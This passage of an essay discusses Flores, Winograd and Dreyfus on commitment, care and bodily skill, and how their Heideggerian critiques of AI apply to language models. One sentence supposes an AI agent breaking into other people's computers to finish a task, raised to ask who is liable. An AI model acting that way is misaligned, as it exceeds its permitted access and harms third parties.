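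Their point about dialogue has lasted a little better. A language model's weights normally stay the same while people are using it. You can invent a category halfway through a conversation and the model will use it sensibly, but the category is lost when the conversation ends unless someone saves it or retrains the model, while the dieticians' new way of describing diets changes how they work the next day. The difference is real but not deep, because an AI system that keeps notes can use the new category in later conversations.

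The typical failure has changed too. In an essay reposted by the website More Dark Than Shark, the technology critic Evgeny Morozov compares the old rule-based systems to a bureaucracy in which the "computer says no" to whatever doesn't fit. A language model almost always produces an answer, but the answer is sometimes made up. Staff using the hospital database could at least tell that something was wrong, whereas they may not discover that an answer is made up until they have relied on it, and then it matters who takes responsibility for it.

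### Who answers for the machine

The claim about commitment doesn't depend on how a program works, so a language model's fluency alone doesn't refute it. Rousse and the computer scientist Peter Denning defended the claim in *Can Machines Be in Language?* (2024), a column in Communications of the ACM. They argued that predicting the words of a promise is very different from making one. A language model could keep a record of people's agreements, but they thought it lacked three things a promise requires: the common sense to grasp what people are concerned about, a body to act with later, and feelings that a broken promise could hurt. They added that when a model causes damage, we blame its designers.

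Two of these three reasons have weakened. Language models are now much better at working out what people want. Many also run as agents that carry out long tasks on a computer, and many promises can be kept that way without a physical body. Denning and Rousse wrote at one point that the models could not "yet" take part in this side of language, though elsewhere in the column they ruled it out completely.

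Their remark about blame describes the law fairly well. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had told a man whose grandmother had died that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. The airline refused to pay and argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to compensate him. Flores and Winograd would have expected the tribunal to hold the company responsible for what its chatbot said.

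Other kinds of harm wouldn't fit the book's account as neatly. An airline's chatbot passes on the airline's offers, well or badly. But if a company gave an AI agent a long task and the agent broke into someone else's computers to finish it, the break-in wouldn't convey any commitment by the company. The victims might still hold the company responsible for failing to prevent it, much as the owner of a dangerous dog may be responsible for a bite.

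The Air Canada ruling shows where one tribunal placed responsibility, but it doesn't show that a computer can *never* make a commitment. The book's own theory gives a reason to doubt that stronger claim, because if commitments depend on shared practices, they can change when the practices do. Companies have no bodies or feelings of their own, yet they sign contracts and pay damages because the law lets them. A legislature could also let an AI agent own money and lose it for breaking a contract. Flores and Winograd would then need some further reason to say that the agent's promises weren't real.

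### Care

Winograd's recent talks suggest such a reason. In *What's up with AI*, the slides for an October 2025 talk, Winograd (2025) listed ten things that might separate people from computers, including consciousness, understanding and autonomy, and then showed a single word, "Care". He also listed "abandoning responsibility" among his worries about AI. At Berkeley that year, according to the newsletter Sendfull, he quoted the philosopher John Haugeland's remark that the trouble with AI is that "computers don't give a damn".

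Care explains why a promise binds someone. The pharmacist keeps her word partly because she cares about the patient and about whether the nurse will trust her next time. A company keeps its word because the people who work there care about such things, or at least about money. An AI agent with a bank account might lose its money without caring, in which case a fine would not punish it.

This fills the gap, but it makes the argument harder to test. Anyone can check whom a court holds responsible, but it is much harder to check whether an agent cares about something or only behaves as if it did, especially if its makers have trained it to avoid fines. Jellinek (2026), in *HCI Seminar 2/20, Terry Winograd, Stanford, What's up with AI?*, shared the abstract of another of Winograd's talks, in which he says that language models have "no real understanding or intention" and that people must always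 provide the care. If a model can explain the joke about the aubergine, that claim depends mostly on what "real" means.

Flores's part in this discussion is known mainly through other people's accounts. On his site Without Why, Rousse credits conversations and collaborations with Flores, among others, with shaping his own work on care. Winograd told his Berkeley audience that Flores compared living with technology to rafting down a fast river, where you can't control the water but can learn to steer.

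Winograd's practical advice is easier to accept than his claim about understanding. He told The Almanac, a local newspaper, in 2026 that people should keep AI out of situations where "human care is really what matters", and you can agree without deciding whether machines understand anything. A hospital patient who wants a friend to visit wants the friend to have chosen to come, and a machine wouldn't give her that even if it said all the right things.

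## Where the two arguments differ, and what Flores and Dreyfus wrote together

In the preface to *Understanding Computers and Cognition*, Flores and Winograd name Heidegger, Gadamer, Maturana and Austin as thinkers who gave them a framework. They don't name Dreyfus there, and they say they have not tried "to assign proper credit for originality". But in *Heidegger et la conception des systèmes informatiques* (1993), the French version of a talk he gave at Berkeley in 1989, Winograd said that Dreyfus's writings had deeply influenced his own work and that people in computing knew Heidegger almost entirely through Dreyfus. They mostly knew Heidegger's ideas about tools and breakdowns, and his more radical questions about being had made little impression on them.

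Dreyfus said more about Winograd than about Flores. In 1992 he credited Winograd with being the first to bring Heidegger into his computer science courses. He also quoted Winograd's remark that it was ironic for MIT's AI laboratory to become the cradle of "Heideggerian AI" after twenty years of open hostility to Dreyfus.

Dreyfus's *Why We Do Not Have to Worry about Speaking the Language of the Computer* (1998) quotes Flores and Winograd's 1986 book with approval. The passage is about programs that accept typed English but can handle only some of it. Users have to find out by trial and error which sentences work, so Flores and Winograd thought it might be quicker to learn a formal language designed for the job. Dreyfus praised a Texas Instruments product in which users built sentences from menus, because the menus accurately showed what the computer could handle. The Coordinator's menus also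 did this.

Flores and Dreyfus both thought Heidegger had left something out, but they disagreed about what. Heidegger called our dealings with things *concern* and our dealings with people *solicitude*. Winograd quotes a paper in which Flores and Ludlow said that Heidegger had described concern precisely but lacked an equally rich framework for solicitude, so they took one from Austin and Searle. Dreyfus wanted a fuller account of the body and turned to Merleau-Ponty. The two additions are compatible, since the same person can use bodily skills and deal with other people.

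### Bodily skill or responsibility to others

By 1998 Dreyfus sounded much closer to Flores and Winograd than he had in 1972. He argued that a speaker usually draws attention to something in a world the listener already shares, rather than passing information from one mind to another. If a dinner guest looks up and says "Goodness, it's eleven", her host can see the clock too. She is pointing out that the evening is nearly over, and he understands because he knows how dinner parties go.

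Dreyfus called this shared background "a set of social skills". Bodies come up only near the end of the paper, in a list of things people have in common. Dreyfus had also changed his mind about the box in the pen. He used to think that people use the context to work out which pen is meant, but he now said that for someone already in the situation, the ambiguity "simply does not arise", which is why the first machine translation researchers had overlooked it.

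Flores and Winograd could have accepted nearly all of this. Their own theory also depends on the skills Dreyfus described, because a pharmacist has to hear "We're out of Tylenol up here" as a request before she can promise anything. They differ from Dreyfus mainly in emphasis, focusing on what people owe each other once they have spoken rather than on what people need in order to understand each other.

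Still, bodily skill and responsibility don't always occur together. A dog may catch a ball more gracefully than its owner, but it can't make promises. Someone who is paralysed can make a promise as well as anyone. A machine could therefore have either without the other, and evidence about one may be of little use in judging the other.

Dreyfus faced a case of this kind in 1992, when a television programme cut between interviews with him and his opponent, Douglas Lenat. Lenat was running Cyc, a project to write down common sense by hand as millions of facts and rules. Dreyfus's claim about the body was answered with the case of Madeleine, a woman the neurologist Oliver Sacks had described. She had been blind from birth and couldn't use her hands to read braille, yet she had acquired common sense from books that people read to her.

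Dreyfus answered that Madeleine was nothing like a computer. She had feelings and a body that other people could move around in the world, and she was an expert at talking to people. This is a good answer to Lenat, but much of it is about her life with other people, which is what Flores and Winograd emphasised. The case suggests that someone can manage with much less bodily skill than the carpenter has, but it doesn't show that a body is unnecessary.

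Language models are a harder case for Dreyfus because they have no body. He discussed a pair of sentences that Lenat had used to show how much a reader has to know: "Mary saw a dog in the window. She wanted it." Here "it" is the dog, but if the second sentence is "She pressed her nose up against it," then "it" is the window. Dreyfus thought that readers work this out by imagining how they would feel and by knowing how to get closer to something behind a barrier. Language models get both versions right without any bodily experience, which counts against the claim that a system needs its own body to understand such sentences.

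The model's ability to identify the dog doesn't count against Flores and Winograd, because nobody has to hold the model responsible for anything when it does so. A lasting practice of holding a machine itself to its word would count against them, if it worked as well as holding a person to theirs. People would have to make agreements with the machine, complain to it when it broke them, and get some redress from it without turning to the company behind it.

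### How strong the claims are

Dreyfus usually stopped short of saying that AI is impossible, despite his reputation for saying so. In 1992 he wrote that nobody had proved even symbolic AI impossible, though it had reached a dead end. In 1998 he wrote that conversation with computers in ordinary language was "not in principle impossible", though he saw good reasons to doubt that current techniques would ever achieve it.

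The techniques Dreyfus discussed were dictionaries, grammars and stored descriptions of typical situations, such as a meal in a restaurant. Choosing between these descriptions leads back to the regress of contexts, and he thought nobody could write the description of the whole everyday world that would end it. Edmund Husserl, Heidegger's teacher, had spent twenty-five years trying to spell out what people take for granted, and at seventy-five he concluded that he was still a beginner. Husserl called the work an infinite task, but Dreyfus thought this was too hopeful and called it "a task one cannot even begin".

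The way to test a forecast like this is to try to build the system. Lenat gave Cyc a 60 per cent chance of success, but decades of work did not produce general common sense. Language models succeeded with different techniques from the ones Dreyfus described, so his forecast about those techniques still stands.

He went further, however, and called it "a chimera" to hope for conversation based on a background that could be analysed as just more information. Whether language models refute this depends on what counts as information. If information means explicit facts and rules, they don't, because nobody gave them the background in that form. But most engineers would call a model's weights information, since they are a long list of numbers that anyone can copy from one computer to another.

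He expected little of the alternatives, as his smaller predictions show. Since AI researchers had failed to make computers read joined-up handwriting, he thought we might all have to learn to write our cheques in a machine-readable script, but neural networks were already reading the amounts on cheques for some American banks.

Winograd was also cautious about language. Dreyfus quotes a 1984 article in which Winograd wrote that programs could not come close to full human understanding of language "at present – and conceivably forever". Two years later he and Flores wrote that a computer can *never* enter into a commitment. The first claim is a forecast about engineering, while the second is about what counts as a commitment, so better engineering alone can't refute the second. The change from "conceivably forever" to "never" therefore doesn't necessarily mean that Winograd had grown more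 confident.

Winograd's later remarks make the word "never" harder to interpret. In 2000 he told Vendelø that he believed thinking was a purely mechanical process, and that he knew of no "ultimate limits" on the kinds of intelligence people might one day build, though it might take a hundred years, or a thousand. But he rejected the idea that someone thinking about a dog activates a computer-like symbol for "dog".

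This doesn't strictly contradict the 1986 book. In the same interview, Winograd described the book as a critique of the belief that minds work by processing symbols, and a machine built like a brain might work differently. But if such a machine lived among people and was as intelligent as they are, it is hard to see why it couldn't make a promise. Either "never" applied only to the kind of computers Flores and Winograd knew, or Winograd thought that responsibility requires more than intelligence. His recent emphasis on care suggests the second.

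Winograd was also a better forecaster than Dreyfus, at least in part. When he was a student, people argued heatedly about whether a computer would need full logical understanding to recognise speech. By 2000 dictation programs were reaching accuracies of up to 90 per cent with statistics and no logical understanding. Winograd expected more such successes as computers gained enough processing power to do an acceptable job. But he didn't expect any of them to feel like a machine thinking as a person does, and he thought real progress towards AI would come from biology rather than more work on computers. Language models came from more data and processing power, and to many of their users they feel very much like a machine thinking as a person does.

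### Whether people should spell out what they do

The two critiques come closest to conflict over what people should do at work. Dreyfus ended his 1998 paper with the fear that people would start to reason like computers, listing the relevant factors and justifying each step. Institutions often ask experts to explain themselves in this way, and he thought such explanations leave them "shorn of their expertise". A nurse who can see that a patient is getting worse may have to defend her judgement by citing his temperature and pulse, though neither is what alarmed her.

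Flores wanted people to be more explicit. In the paper that Winograd quotes, Flores and Ludlow said that people in offices are more or less blind to the commitments they make as they work and talk, and recommended designing communication to make people more aware of those commitments. Flores thought designers needed a theory first and couldn't find out how to do this just by asking users, because people are no better at describing the structure of their conversations than at describing how they walk.

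Winograd contrasts this with the work of Pelle Ehn, a Swedish researcher whose project developed computer tools with newspaper graphics workers. Ehn wanted designers to learn enough of the trade to support the workers' skills without having to describe those skills formally. The workers could try out mock-ups and see what got in their way. Ehn's approach is much closer to Dreyfus's than to Flores's, although it was Flores who had studied with Dreyfus.

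Part of the conflict disappears because a promise isn't a skill. A tennis player may play worse if she thinks about her wrist, but writing down the pharmacist's promise to deliver by two o'clock doesn't weaken it and, if anything, makes it clearer. But making requests and promises *well* is a skill, and being explicit can spoil it. Dreyfus took an example from the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, who described a society in which people exchange gifts. A return gift has to come later and be different, because handing back the same thing at once amounts to a refusal. People there know this without needing a rule. A giver who announced "I request a gift of similar value by Friday" would no longer be giving a gift.

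Bourdieu's view is also partly compatible with Flores's. Bourdieu and Dreyfus both accepted that people appeal to rules when something has gone wrong, but they thought it was a mistake to assume that the same rules had been guiding people all along. Someone could agree with them and still think that colleagues who keep letting each other down should learn to say exactly who has promised what.

Researchers could help settle the matter by training some teams to name their requests and promises, leaving similar teams untrained, and comparing their missed deadlines and the quality of their work. If Dreyfus is right, the training should help new or struggling teams but slow down those that already work well together. If Flores is right, even good teams should benefit, because they too are blind to some of their commitments. The Coordinator's uneven record in factories and laboratories doesn't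 show who is right, because the work differed as well as the people.

### Disclosing New Worlds

By the time they wrote together, Flores and Dreyfus had each developed half of an idea about how practices change. Flores thought that new tools change what people do and so, over time, what kind of people they are, which made design political as well as technical. Dreyfus, returning in 1992 to Bourdieu's discussion of gift-giving, observed that someone who has mastered a custom can sometimes do what nobody has done before, such as give a new kind of gift, and everyone will see afterwards that it was exactly right.

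Flores and Dreyfus combined their arguments in *Disclosing New Worlds*, written with Charles Spinosa, a Shakespeare scholar who became a management consultant. It appeared in 1995 as a long article in the philosophy journal *Inquiry*, with commentaries by Charles Taylor, Robert Solomon, and others, and in 1997 as a book. The three argue that people are at their best when changing the everyday practices of their culture rather than reflecting on them from a distance. They call this kind of change "making history" and find it in the work of entrepreneurs, active citizens, and cultural figures such as Martin Luther King.

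A "world" here is something like the carpenter's workshop on a larger scale, with equipment, purposes and roles, and a style that makes them fit together. Sometimes a person notices that something doesn't fit. Most people ignore it, but a few keep returning to it until they find a way to change the practice. They may make a marginal custom central, borrow a custom from another part of life, or make clear something that people already half understood.

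One of the book's cases is Mothers Against Drunk Driving, an American campaign that Candy Lightner founded in 1980 after a drunk driver killed her thirteen-year-old daughter. Drunk driving was already illegal, and everyone knew it was dangerous. But people often treated the deaths as bad luck, and a host might offer his guests one more drink for the road. The campaign pressed for tougher laws and helped change what people expected of one another. It became normal for a host to take a guest's keys, and for one person in a group to agree to stay sober and drive the others home.

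Both critiques are useful here. Lightner saw that the custom was wrong by living with the damage it had done to her life, rather than by deducing it from a principle, and other people came to see it too. Dreyfus had always defended this kind of perception. The result was a change in who answers to whom, which was Flores's subject. The case also suggests that it helps to be explicit when someone who is coping smoothly needs to be interrupted, like the host who poured one for the road.

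The theory is more useful for explaining how practices change than for judging which changes are good. The book's example of an entrepreneur is King Gillette, who introduced the disposable razor blade. Men had kept a razor for years and looked after it, and Gillette got them used to throwing blades away. It's not obvious that anyone should admire this change, least of all a follower of Heidegger, who worried that modern technology turns everything into something to be used up.

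A demagogue may also sense what is bothering people and lead them into a new way of life, with much worse results than a new razor. Heidegger joined the Nazi party in 1933. A defender of the book could reply that a dictatorship stops everyone else from making history, and so fails by the book's own standard. This reply rules out the dictator, but it doesn't help much in judging Gillette, or in deciding between two groups of citizens who want opposite changes.

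In 2000 Mark Wrathall and Jeff Malpas edited a two-volume collection of essays in Dreyfus's honour. Winograd wrote the foreword to the second volume, and Flores contributed an essay, "Heideggerian Thinking and the Transformation of Business Practice". Solomon also contributed an essay, on trust, and Dreyfus responded to the contributors at the end. In 2001 Solomon and Flores published *Building Trust*, in which they described trust as an emotional skill that people build by making and keeping commitments.
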